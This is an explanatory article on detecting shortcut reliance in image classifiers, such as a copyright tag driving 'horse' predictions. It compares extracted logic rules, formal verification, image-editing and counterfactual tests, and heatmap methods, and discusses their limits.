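Rounding activations to true or false makes some shortcuts impossible for the rules to express. Suppose a tag raises the activations of 20 kernels by 0.5 each, and each kernel's weight for "horse" is 0.2 higher than its weight for the strongest other class. The tag then raises the score for "horse" relative to that class by $20 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 2$ points. If "horse" was 1.5 points behind, the network's answer changes to "horse". But if none of the 20 activations crosses its threshold, every literal keeps its value, so any rule set over those literals gives the same answer with and without the tag, even if a better rule learner produced it.

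Short rule sets lose more of the distinctions the network makes. The first X-ray rules used five kernels, which can form only $2^5 = 32$ combinations of active and inactive kernels. The rules give the same answer for all pictures with the same combination, even if the network treats those pictures very differently.

If the rules leave out something the network uses, the omission can only show up in the pictures on which the two disagree. Suppose a rule set has 97% fidelity on 1,000 chest scans, so it disagrees with the network on 30. One hospital's metal token appears in 25 of the scans, and the network answers "pneumonia" for all 25. The rules have no condition for the token and disagree with the network on 20 of those scans. The token then appears in 20 of the 30 disagreements but in only 2.5% of all scans. Anyone who looked through the 30 pictures would notice this, but someone who read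 only the rules and the fidelity figure would miss it.

Overall fidelity can also hide rules that exaggerate a shortcut, as the face classifier's rules did with earrings.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. Her main point is that the simpler model can make almost identical predictions from completely different features.

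Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Since both correlate with race in the data, a model fitted to the predictions could use race and still match them fairly well. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks this was a mistake and considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

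If Rudin is right about COMPAS, the imitation used an objectionable feature and made COMPAS appear to use it too, though it may not. The horse example shows the opposite error, because the imitation uses an innocent feature and so makes a model that relies on a shortcut look sound.

Rudin also argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so nobody can trust it or the model. This seems too strong for someone looking for shortcuts. They can test a suspicious rule on the network, and a rule set that is wrong on a tenth of the pictures can still point to a real shortcut. The argument does work against using such rules to conclude that a model has no shortcuts, since the model could be using one on the pictures where the rules disagree with it.

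Rudin adds that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the original model. This is correct about what a model relies on if "perfectly faithful" covers every possible picture, because two classifiers that always give the same answer also respond to every edit in the same way. But rules that match the model on every tested picture may still differ from it on others. Rudin suggests calling imitations "summaries of predictions" and, where decisions matter, using models that people can understand in the first place. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. She grants that this kind of understanding is much harder to define for images.

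#### Do the network's own features help?

Rules from ERIC and similar methods use the network's own kernels, so they can't bring in a feature from outside, as ProPublica's model did with race. This narrows the objection considerably, but a network computes many things that hardly affect its answer. ERIC's tree can still split on a leg kernel that only correlates with the answer instead of the tag kernel that causes it.

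*Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, makes a similar criticism of rules that imitate a model. Its alternative, Symbolic XAI, estimates how much each connection inside the network contributed to a prediction, then uses those estimates to score logical combinations of input features. For a text described as "not very good", the combination "not and good" contributes to a negative verdict, while "good" without "not" would count against it. The resulting formulas are closer to the network's computation than a tree fitted to its answers, but they are only as trustworthy as the estimates.

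#### Do the rules become the model?

NeSyFOLD suggests that if the rules replace the network's final layers, they make the decisions themselves, so there is no separate model that they could describe inaccurately.

That is true of the new classifier, but it doesn't help someone who has to check the old one. The two can differ a lot. In the ERIC experiments, the ten original networks classified 95.0% to 99.6% of their training pictures correctly, while the versions that ended in rules classified 73.4% to 91.0% correctly.

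The reply is also incomplete for the new classifier. The system now decides exactly by the rule "If kernel 31 is active and kernel 7 is not, then horse". But if kernel 31 responds to tags as well as legs, the rule is perfectly faithful and still misleads anyone who thinks kernel 31 detects only legs.

### Could rules prove that a shortcut is absent?

One picture is enough to prove reliance: erase the tag, and the answer changes. Absence is a claim about every picture. For a set of pixels $T$ where the tag appears, it means that there is no pair $x, x'$ with

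$$x_i = x'_i \text{ for every pixel } i \notin T, \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) \neq f(x').$$

Nobody can check this by trying every picture, because even at 28 by 28 pixels there are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white pictures, a number with 237 digits. But if someone can write the network as a logical formula, a SAT solver can search for such a pair without listing every picture. A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

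Even then, the statement above is stricter than a person would want. It rules out any use of those pixels, so a network that recognises a hoof in the lower left corner would fail. Restricting the claim to tags requires an exact definition of a tag, in any font and position, and people use learned classifiers for images because they can't write such definitions.

#### The Deep Convolutional DNF Learner

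In *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (2021), Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues extract formulas with this kind of proof in mind. They use binary neural networks, in which every unit outputs one of two values, so no activations need rounding after training. The inputs must also be binary, so the researchers convert each colour channel of a picture separately into a pattern of black and white dots, as newspapers do with photographs.

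Their method, the Deep Convolutional DNF Learner (DCDL), imitates the network one layer at a time:

1. For each kernel, it collects the small patches that the kernel processes and the kernel's output for each patch.
2. It searches for a formula that predicts the output from the patch. The formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a set of conditions joined by "and". An example is "(pixel 6 and not pixel 8) or pixel 9".
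3. It slides the formula across the picture, as the network does with the kernel, and passes the results to the formulas for the next layer.
4. It handles max pooling, a step that keeps the largest value in each small area, with a plain "or", which is exact for binary values.
5. It finds one more formula for the final layer.

The search in step 2 starts from a random formula with up to 40 alternatives and repeatedly picks an example that the formula gets wrong. If the formula should have been true, the search removes conditions from one alternative. If it should have been false, the search adds a condition to the alternative that wrongly applied. The search is needed because complete tables get too big. The kernels in the main experiments covered two by two positions, so a first-layer kernel has only 16 possible inputs on a black-and-white picture. A second-layer kernel takes input from eight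 first-layer kernels, so it has $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs.

Burkhardt and colleagues tested DCDL on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Each network separated one class from the rest, and half the pictures came from that class. They also replaced the search with decision trees, which gave higher fidelity. The table shows that version next to a tree that treats the whole network as a black box. The last column applies the earlier formula for unrelated mistakes to the average accuracies of the network and DCDL.

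| Dataset | Network accuracy | DCDL accuracy | Black-box fidelity | DCDL fidelity | Expected from unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 66% | 67% | 83% | 56% |

Following the layers clearly helps, most of all on CIFAR-10, and DCDL's fidelity is well above the level that accuracy alone would produce. With the original search, fidelity was 90%, 93% and 73%. But these were small networks, and CIFAR-10 was hard for them even with only two classes.

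Burkhardt and colleagues aim for formal verification but don't carry it out in the study. They acknowledge that the formulas for real-world data are too large to inspect by eye, but argue that a solver could still process them. However, a proof about the formulas applies to the network only where the two agree. On MNIST they disagree on 5% of the test pictures, and nobody knows how often they disagree elsewhere.

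This problem is avoidable for binary networks, because a solver can work on an exact logical translation of the network instead of extracted rules. Burkhardt and colleagues cite earlier work that does this. The proof would still be about the black-and-white dots, though. Converting a photograph to dots spreads rounding errors to neighbouring pixels, so erasing a tag from the photograph can change dots outside the tag. A proof restricted to the tag's own pixels wouldn't cover those changes.

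#### Specifications in words

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid defining concepts by pixels. They let people write conditions in ordinary words and used CLIP to give the words a meaning. A typical condition is "if the network predicts truck, then wheels are more strongly present than ears".

They tested a ResNet18 on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, labelled with 18 attributes such as "wheels" and "metallic". The network turns each picture into 512 numbers, $z$, and a linear final layer picks the class. Mangal and colleagues learned a linear map from these numbers to CLIP's embeddings and defined the strength of concept $k$ as

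$$\text{strength}_k = \cos(Mz + d,\; v_k),$$

where $M$ and $d$ describe the map, and $v_k$ is CLIP's average embedding of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

A solver then looks for a counterexample, which is any $z$ that the final layer classifies as "truck" even though ears are stronger than wheels. The search takes a few seconds at most because every condition in it is linear. If there is no counterexample, the specification holds for every $z$ in the region searched.

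The main problem was the choice of region. Mangal and colleagues took the lowest and highest values of each of the 512 numbers over the pictures classified as "truck" and searched the whole box between them. That box contains many combinations that no picture produces. If two numbers always rise and fall together, the box still includes points where one is high and the other is low. Many violations seemed to come from such points. Smaller boxes gave smaller violations, but the three boxes in which every specification held for trucks or cars each contained only one valid point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that properties hold only in small regions.

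Someone looking for shortcuts can't easily dismiss a counterexample because it is an unusual combination. A tagged sports car is also a combination that the training pictures lack. Such a counterexample might be noise or might be the failure that matters, and it is hard to tell which because the solver returns only a list of 512 numbers, not a picture.

The proofs also depend on whether the map and CLIP represent the concepts correctly. The map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings on test pictures, so it could miss something the network uses. For trucks, the expected comparisons mostly held, except those involving "text", the attribute closest to a copyright tag. Mangal and colleagues recommend verifying only concepts that CLIP represents well, which could leave out a copyright tag.

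Even if a proof of this kind is sound, the network could still rely on the tag. The rule "If horse, then legs are stronger than tag" compares how strongly the network encodes the two features when it answers "horse". The network could encode the tag more weakly than the legs, and the tag could still change its answer.

Later work has moved away from such proofs. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) applies statistics to the same kind of comparison to locate faults and monitor a network in use. Two papers called *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025 and 2026) focus on breaking concept-based properties, and the 2026 paper aims to eliminate shortcuts by doing so.

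Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, come closer to reliance by erasing concepts from the network's internal numbers. They look for two kinds of minimal set:

- a set of concepts that is enough to keep the answer when they erase all the other concepts on their list;
- a set of concepts whose erasure changes the answer.

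For some ship pictures, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the answer "ship", and for some deer pictures, "forest" was enough for "deer". In both cases, the model seems to rely on the background.

Checking that one concept out of 20 is sufficient in principle requires trying all $2^{19}$, or 524,288, combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the answer away from the original. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail. For example, a network might answer "horse" for legs alone, "cow" for legs and a fence, and "horse" again for legs, a fence and a rider. On a picture with all three, legs would wrongly be judged sufficient, because the single run with everything else erased gives the same answer as the full picture.

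Erasure also removes only the concepts on the list. If "copyright tag" isn't listed, the network's internal values can still carry information about the tag in every test. "Legs are sufficient" then means that legs are sufficient together with everything missing from the list, which may include the tag.

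## What happens when the suspected feature is removed from the image?

High agreement between a rule and a network doesn't show whether the network relies on a tag or on the legs that usually appear with it, but editing the images can. In the earlier example, the network answers "horse" exactly when a picture has a copyright tag, and the false rule is "if legs, then horse". Erasing the tag from the 490 tagged horse pictures changes every one of the network's answers, but the rule predicts no change. The legs, grass and lighting stay the same, so none of them can explain the different answers.

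### Two things to check after a removal

One check is whether the removal switches off the predicate. This tests the predicate's name, since a kernel that detects tags should go quiet when the tag disappears. The other check is whether the removal changes the class, which tests reliance. The results can differ:

| Predicate turns off? | Class changes? | What this suggests for the picture |
|---|---|---|
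| Yes | Yes | The network relies on the removed content, possibly through this predicate |
| Yes | No | The predicate responds to the content, but the answer doesn't depend on it |
| No | Yes | The network relies on the content through other features |
| No | No | The content doesn't matter here, or the edit left some of it behind |

Even when both change, the predicate may not be the cause, because other kernels may also respond to the tag. Testing the predicate by itself requires switching off its kernel inside the network, as Ngan and colleagues did with groups of kernels.

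A change of class is also a coarse measure. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure how far the removal lowers the score of the original class $c$:

$$\Delta = s_c(x) - s_c(x')$$

Here $x'$ is the copy of the image without the cue. If "horse" leads "cow" by four points and the tag contributes two of them, erasing the tag doesn't change the answer, but the same tag could determine the answer for an image where the lead is only one point. Measuring the lead over the next class is safer than measuring the score alone, because removing the cue can lower every score equally.

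Wang and Lu also test whether a cue's effect stays at the cue's location inside the network. They run the network on the pictures with and without the cue. At a chosen layer, they then replace the values at the cue's location in the first run with those from the second. In early layers, this swap reproduces most of the effect of removing the cue from the picture. In later layers it often doesn't, because the cue has already influenced values elsewhere. So the network may still rely on the tag even if blanking out the lower left corner of the last convolutional layer doesn't change the answer.

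### How VisionLogic connects predicates to image regions

VisionLogic makes the predicate check part of the naming process. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, designed it for any network that ends in a single linear layer, which includes many convolutional networks and vision transformers. Its predicates come from the features that this last layer receives. They have since revised the method, which now works as follows:

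1. For a picture that the network assigns to class $c$, rank the features by their contribution to that class, $w_{cj}a_j$.
2. Start from the constants $b$ and add the features' contributions to all the class scores in that order. Stop as soon as $c$ has the highest score. The features added so far are the picture's list.
3. Do this for the training pictures that the network classifies correctly. For each class, the threshold of a feature is the lowest value it had on any picture where it made the list. The predicate is true at or above that threshold.
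4. On a new picture, take each predicate that is true and whose feature is on the picture's own list. Use a heatmap to propose where in the picture the feature's value comes from, draw boxes around the strongest areas, and blur them. If the predicate stays on, include weaker areas and try again.

For networks whose features can be negative, VisionLogic adds predicates for strongly negative values. Each class has its own thresholds, so the same feature value can count as active for "horse" and inactive for "cow".

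The lists are short, with a median length of one feature for ResNet-50 and three for a standard vision transformer. The median class had seven predicates in total in ResNet-50, which a person could easily look through, and 95 in the transformer.

But a short list that reproduces the answer can omit a shortcut that decides it. Suppose three features make these contributions to a picture's scores, and the constants are zero:

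| Feature | Adds to "horse" | Adds to "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 3 | 1 |
| Tag | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

VisionLogic adds the legs first. "Horse" then leads 3 to 1, so VisionLogic stops, and the list contains only the legs. Yet without the tag, "cow" would win 5 to 4. The list shows which features are enough to give the answer when all the others are zero, but in the actual picture the others are not zero.

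#### From rules to predicates

The first version of VisionLogic also used the predicates to classify pictures. For each class, it ranked predicates by how often they were true on training pictures, then assigned each new picture the class whose ranking best fit the picture's predicates. On ImageNet, these answers matched the network's on 62% of pictures for ResNet-50 and on 70% to 72% for three other networks. For ResNet-50, the predicates gave the right class on 57.8% of pictures, compared with 80.9% for the network itself.

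The revised version presents predicates instead of rules that assign classes by themselves. The network assigns the class, and the predicates describe the features behind that decision. This avoids the problem of low fidelity, but it gives the reader a list of predicates for each class rather than a set of conditions that imply the class.

#### What the blur test shows

Geng and colleagues accept a region once blurring it turns the predicate off, whether or not the predicted class changes. The boxes therefore show what keeps a predicate active, but not necessarily what the network relies on to predict the class.

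The boxes are also large. In a test on 100 pictures, the search found a region for 116 of 129 ResNet-50 predicates (89.9%), and the median region covered 46% of the picture. A similar search with randomly placed boxes of about the same area succeeded for 105 of the 129 (81.4%), with a median region covering 61%. Using the heatmaps therefore led to more successes and smaller regions. But blurring a large part of a picture turns off most predicates wherever the blur falls, so a success by itself is weak evidence about what the predicate detects.

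The test can also miss a feature that the predicate does respond to. In the first version's experiments, the top-ranked predicate for a class often represented the whole object, such as an entire church. Masking any single part left the predicate on, and only masking the whole church turned it off. A "horse" predicate that combined legs, body and tag might likewise stay on when someone removed only the tag.

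VisionLogic's boxes include the background, though it can also display only the part of each box that a separate model classifies as foreground. This makes the pictures easier to read, but it's a bad setting for finding shortcuts because it could hide a tag or a patch of snow.

### Can people predict the model's answers?

Geng and colleagues tested whether these boxes help people understand a model, using a design from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). After screening, 465 people took part online. They studied example pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. The three sessions had 5, 10 and 15 examples. Depending on the group, the examples came with boxes from VisionLogic, boxes from one of two earlier methods for finding recurring visual concepts (ACE and CRAFT), an uninformative explanation, or no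 explanation. No group saw explanations for the new pictures.

One task was to predict whether a model would answer "husky" or "wolf". The results in the third session were:

| Explanation | People in group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic | 30 | 91.0% |
| ACE | 40 | 74.6% |
| None | 25 | 70.3% |
| CRAFT | 35 | 65.3% |

The group given the explanation got about one and a half more answers correct out of seven than the group given none. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.03$ after correction for multiple comparisons).

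The benefit was less clear on the other tasks. For otters and beavers, the VisionLogic group did significantly better than the ACE and CRAFT groups but not than the group without explanations. For kit foxes and red foxes, no group did better than the one without explanations. Colin and colleagues had found the same when they tested heatmaps on these foxes. They suggest that such explanations show people where to look but not what to look for, which is little help when two animals differ in small details of the same body parts.

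#### What was biased

The husky task is a standard test of bias detection. Colin and colleagues describe its classifier as relying on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. Geng and colleagues adopted the task but did not describe the bias in their own data.

Any method that marks regions can easily show a background. In the study by Colin and colleagues, the heatmap method Grad-CAM raised the share of correct predictions in the third session from 62.9% to 84.1%. That gain is about as large as VisionLogic's, although the studies used different participants and numbers of examples. Much of the benefit may therefore come from marking the snow, regardless of the method used.

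#### Predicting answers and finding a shortcut

Someone who notices that the model labels an image "wolf" whenever it contains snow can predict its labels well. But participants in the study were never asked to name the feature, and some may have used a related cue, such as the picture's brightness.

The examples were also a strong hint that something was wrong, because the classifier misclassified 10 of the 20 pictures. Colin and colleagues chose them this way to stop people from scoring well by naming the real animal. A person who checked a network with 98% accuracy on ordinary pictures would see only about one mistake in 50.

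A more direct test is to ask people which features bias a model. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment in which Leon Sixt and colleagues did this with artificial pictures, for which they knew the right answer. They tested two kinds of explanation, one based on concepts and the other on altered images, and people did no better with either than with none.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) compared normal models with models trained on data containing planted shortcuts. The explanations could reveal reliance on a visible shortcut if the user already knew what to look for, but couldn't conclusively reveal an unknown one. This is partly because a tester may only have images without the shortcut, and on those images a biased model's explanations can look much like a normal model's. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disagrees,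 arguing that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

The husky result falls between these positions. It shows that people can identify a model's shortcut from boxes when the examples display it clearly, but not that they would find a small tag in a collection nobody suspected.

### FocaLogic

*FocaLogic* (Zhao, Chen and Xu, 2026) starts by removing as much of an image as it can without changing the network's predicted class, then writes what remains as a logical expression. It uses only the network's predictions, so it also works on models whose internal values are secret.

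A segmentation model divides the picture into regions. FocaLogic then removes one region at a time and keeps every version that still gets the original answer. It repeats this with each of those versions until removing any further region would change the answer. The remaining sets of regions are the picture's minimal sets.

In the example that Zhao and colleagues give, a picture has three minimal sets:

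$$\{1,2,3,5\},\quad \{1,2,3,6\},\quad \{1,4\}$$

Region 1 is in all three, so it goes outside the brackets. What remains is region 4 on one side, and regions 2 and 3 with either 5 or 6 on the other. The expression is

$$1 \text{ and } \big(4 \text{ or } (2 \text{ and } 3 \text{ and } (5 \text{ or } 6))\big).$$

Suppose, for example, that the regions are the body of a horse (1), its legs (2), its head (3), a copyright tag (4), a rider (5) and a fence (6). The network then outputs "horse" if it receives the body and the tag, or if it receives the body, legs and head with either the rider or the fence.

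According to this expression, erasing only the tag wouldn't change the answer, because the legs, head and rider would still be enough. A simple removal test on this picture would therefore find no reliance on the tag. But if a hedge hid the legs, the answer would depend on the tag. FocaLogic can reveal a shortcut that substitutes for the intended features in this way, while removing one cue at a time would miss it.

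FocaLogic guarantees only that removing any *single* region from a minimal set changes the answer. Removing two at once might still restore it. Zhao and colleagues claim more, that no set smaller than a final one keeps the answer unless it is also a final set. Their own example contradicts this, because to reach $\{1,4\}$, FocaLogic must have passed through a valid set of three regions, which is smaller than $\{1,2,3,5\}$ and isn't one of the final sets.

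The expression also applies to only one picture and isn't a rule for the class, since region 4 in the next picture is something else.

#### Focus precision and recall

To compare many pictures, Zhao and colleagues measure how much of each minimal set lies on the object that the label names. For one set,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{area of the set on the object}}{\text{area of the set}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{area of the set on the object}}{\text{area of the object}}.$$

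Precision and recall are averaged over each picture's minimal sets and then over the pictures. Low precision means the remaining regions are mostly background, and low recall means they cover little of the object.

Suppose the horse covers 30% of the picture (20% for its body, 5% for its legs and 5% for its head), the rider and the fence cover 10% each, and the tag covers 1%.

| Minimal set | Area of set | Area on horse | Precision | Recall |
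|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body, legs, head, rider | 40% | 30% | 75% | 100% |
| Body, legs, head, fence | 40% | 30% | 75% | 100% |
| Body, tag | 21% | 20% | 95% | 67% |
| Average | | | 82% | 89% |

The set with the tag has the highest precision because the tag is so small. These measures are based on area, so they are better suited to finding reliance on a large background than on a small mark, which they could easily miss. A tag could also disappear during segmentation, because FocaLogic merges everything the segmentation missed, along with regions below 0.1% of the picture, into a single leftover region.

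#### A biased model and an ordinary one

Zhao and colleagues tested the measures on a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, trained on biased data. They used ten ImageNet classes and replaced the pictures in three of them with generated ones. In the training pictures, the acoustic guitars were green, the coffee mugs stood in front of a pure red background, and the soccer balls came with a player. The test pictures broke these patterns, for example, with mugs on grass.

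| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Biased | 70% | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The drop from 0.72 to 0.18 is large, but the two models differ in much more than the bias. The ordinary model learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes from photographs, while the biased one learned ten classes, three of them from generated images. The test pictures seem to differ too, since the ordinary model's figures are identical to those in another of the paper's experiments, which used one picture from each ImageNet class.

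The number of classes can affect the scores by itself. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained on only ten classes had lower precision and recall than the ordinary model on those classes, although its accuracy was higher. One possible reason is that a network outputs some class even for a nearly empty picture. With ten equally common classes, that default answer would match about a tenth of the pictures, and FocaLogic could prune away the whole object in them without changing the model's answer. With 1,000 classes, this would happen for about one picture in a thousand.

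A fair comparison would train two networks on the same ten classes, with the same number of images and the same share of generated ones, so that only the colours, backgrounds and players differ. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the bias.

The green guitars also show a limit of removing regions. If the network recognised guitars by their colour, FocaLogic would still count its focus as correct, because the colour is on the guitar itself. Testing for a colour shortcut requires changing the guitar's colour without removing the guitar.

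### Did the missing feature change the answer, or did the edit?

Every test so far gives the network a picture with a blurred or missing part, unlike the pictures it learned from. Its answer might change because the feature is gone or because the picture looks strange.

The second effect can be very strong. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50 that had correctly labelled a flatworm now labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. This happened even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the network's predictions were unrelated to the original object. A grid of black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the squares themselves.

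Blacking out parts of an image makes it hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the regions that an explanation ranked as most important, a ResNet's answers changed about as quickly as when they blacked out random regions.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed region. VisionLogic's blur leaves no black squares, but Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it can leave cues intact or create artefacts at the edges of a box. Blurring makes a copyright tag unreadable but leaves a patch of snow white, so a background shortcut could survive the test meant to remove it. Zhao and colleagues don't say what replaces a region that FocaLogic prunes, which makes its results harder to judge.

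Jain and colleagues suggest two remedies. With a vision transformer, the tester can leave some patches out instead of painting over them. When they tried this, the transformer usually kept its answer or gave a related one. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so they retrained one on pictures with half the patches blacked out. Retraining reduced the problem, but it changes the network under test.

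A simpler precaution is to make a control edit, such as erasing an equally large patch of grass in the opposite corner. If erasing the tag from 100 horse pictures changes 18 answers and erasing the grass changes three, the tag probably accounts for about 15 of the changes. Adding the feature to other pictures also helps. A clumsy edit might make a network stop answering "horse", but it would rarely make it classify a sports car as a horse, as the pasted tag did in the PASCAL VOC experiment.

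### Making the edited picture look normal

#### Inpainting

Inpainting fills the hole with plausible content, usually from a model trained to generate images. It would replace a tag on a lawn with more grass, for example. The result looks more natural than a black box, but the model bases the filling on what usually appears in such a place, so it may put back something like the feature the tester removed. The result is worth checking, by eye or with a separate detector, to make sure the feature is gone.

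#### Generated counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows what a picture would have looked like if one thing had been different. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses such images to test whether a network that diagnoses heart disease from X-rays relies on pacemakers. Patients with heart disease often have a pacemaker, which makes it a likely shortcut.

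Their method, FastDiME, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps:

1. Add noise to the X-ray, but not so much that the patient's anatomy is lost.
2. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while other terms keep it close to the original.
3. Restrict the changes to the area that differs most from the original, and restore the rest.
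4. Give both images to the diagnosis network and compare its confidence.

An image and its edited copy show the same patient, so differences between patients can't explain a change in the network's output. Comparing the network's accuracy on patients with and without pacemakers would be easier, but Weng and colleagues point out that a gap could come from other differences between the two groups, such as how ill the patients are.

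To check the method, the researchers planned to train networks with known degrees of bias. In one training set, every picture with the target label also had the suspected shortcut, while in the other two, 75% and 50% did. If the test measures reliance on the shortcut, removing the shortcut should affect the first network most and the last least. The researchers applied this design to pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays, ruler marks in pictures of skin lesions, and smiles in images used to estimate age. Each test needs a classifier for the suspected feature, so someone has to suspect the feature first and find labelled examples of it.

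Other generators search for features instead, by changing a picture until the network's answer changes. A person then looks at what is different. *DocVCE* (2025) did this with scanned documents. Its generated images often gained or lost an identification number, and in some cases this alone changed the predicted type of document. Earlier work with heatmaps had found the same shortcut, so the two methods agree here.

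A generated image can also change more than one thing. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of generators that change a person's hair colour and gender together, because the two are correlated in the training data. Either change could then explain the model's new answer. Describing the edit in words doesn't solve this. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editing falls back on correlations the generator has learned, so even a small edit can cause unrelated changes. Restricting the edit to one area, as FastDiME does, helps with a pacemaker but would help less with a feature spread over the whole picture.

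#### The same object on a new background

If the suspected feature is the background, the tester can cut out the object and paste it elsewhere. The cut edges are an artefact, so comparing the pasted picture with the original would mix the effect of the edges with that of the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) avoids this by pasting the object in both conditions. In one set of pictures, called Mixed-Same, each object gets a background from another picture of its own class. In the other, Mixed-Rand, it gets a background from a random class. The measure of reliance is

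$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

Both sets have cut edges, so the edges should affect them about equally. But the gap combines two effects, because the random background removes support for the right class and may also add support for a wrong one.

Wang and Lu use the same kind of swap for birds and cars, in collections that researchers assembled from separate objects and backgrounds. For other edits, they discard pairs in which the removal failed, changed much else, left obvious traces or hardly lowered the score. Discarding the last group suits their purpose of following cues that matter through the network, but someone who wants to know how often a network relies on a feature has to keep the pairs that show no effect.

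Swapping the background replaces everything behind the object at once, so in the horse pictures the tag would disappear along with the grass and the fence. A large gap would show that the network relies on something outside the animal, but the tester would still have to erase the tag alone to find out whether the network relies on the tag.

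## How do rules compare with heatmaps?

Researchers have to notice the tag before they can erase it. Heatmaps led them to it in PASCAL VOC, and rules over kernels might have done the same. Both methods can start from the same numbers inside a network, but they discard different parts.

### How a heatmap is made

The simplest kind is a gradient map. For each pixel $p$, it shows how strongly the score of class $c$ would respond to a slight change in that pixel:

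$$M_p = \left|\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

These maps are usually speckled, and several methods refine them. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the picture with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black picture to the real one. Guided backpropagation lets only positive signals pass back through the network.

Grad-CAM uses kernels instead of pixels, usually those of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over the $N$ positions in kernel $k$'s grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$. At each position, it then adds up the weighted activations of all the kernels and keeps the total if it is positive:

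$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad H(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

Relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse tag, works backwards from the class score. It divides the share $R_j$ of each unit $j$ among the units in the layer before, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

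If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs get 4 and 2. This splitting continues back to the pixels, whose shares make up the heatmap.

Gradients and shares can differ a lot. Suppose the "horse" score includes 4 times the brightness of one corner pixel. The gradient at that pixel is 4 whether the pixel is white or black, but the pixel's share is 4 when it is white (brightness 1) and 0 when it is black. Lapuschkin and colleagues make the same distinction, explaining that a gradient shows how the score would change if this picture changed slightly, not what produced the score.

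Grad-CAM is the easiest of these to compare with extracted rules because it uses the same grids of activations as ERIC. Grad-CAM adds the activations across kernels, so its map can show that something in the lower left corner supports "horse" but not which kernel responded. ERIC adds them across positions, so a rule can show that kernel 12 matters but not where in the picture it was active.

### Grouping many heatmaps

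A heatmap covers one picture, so a person who checks a whole class has to look through hundreds of them and remember what they have in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated much of this with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heatmap by relevance propagation for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
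4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the links. If the heatmaps fell into four completely separate groups, the four smallest eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would not, so a jump suggests how many groups there are.

A person then looks at the groups. The Fisher vector model's horse pictures fell into four groups. One was for riders, one was for show-ring scenery, and the other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures.

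SpRAy also found the padding shortcut in the neural network, which the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 VOC classes by hand. The heatmaps for "aeroplane" fell into clearly separate groups, one of which highlighted the padding.

This removes part of the advantage rules get from covering a whole class at once. But SpRAy groups heatmaps by where they are bright, not by what the bright areas show, which is probably why one tag produced two groups. A tag that appeared in a different place in every picture might not form a group at all, while a kernel that detects the tag would respond to it anywhere.

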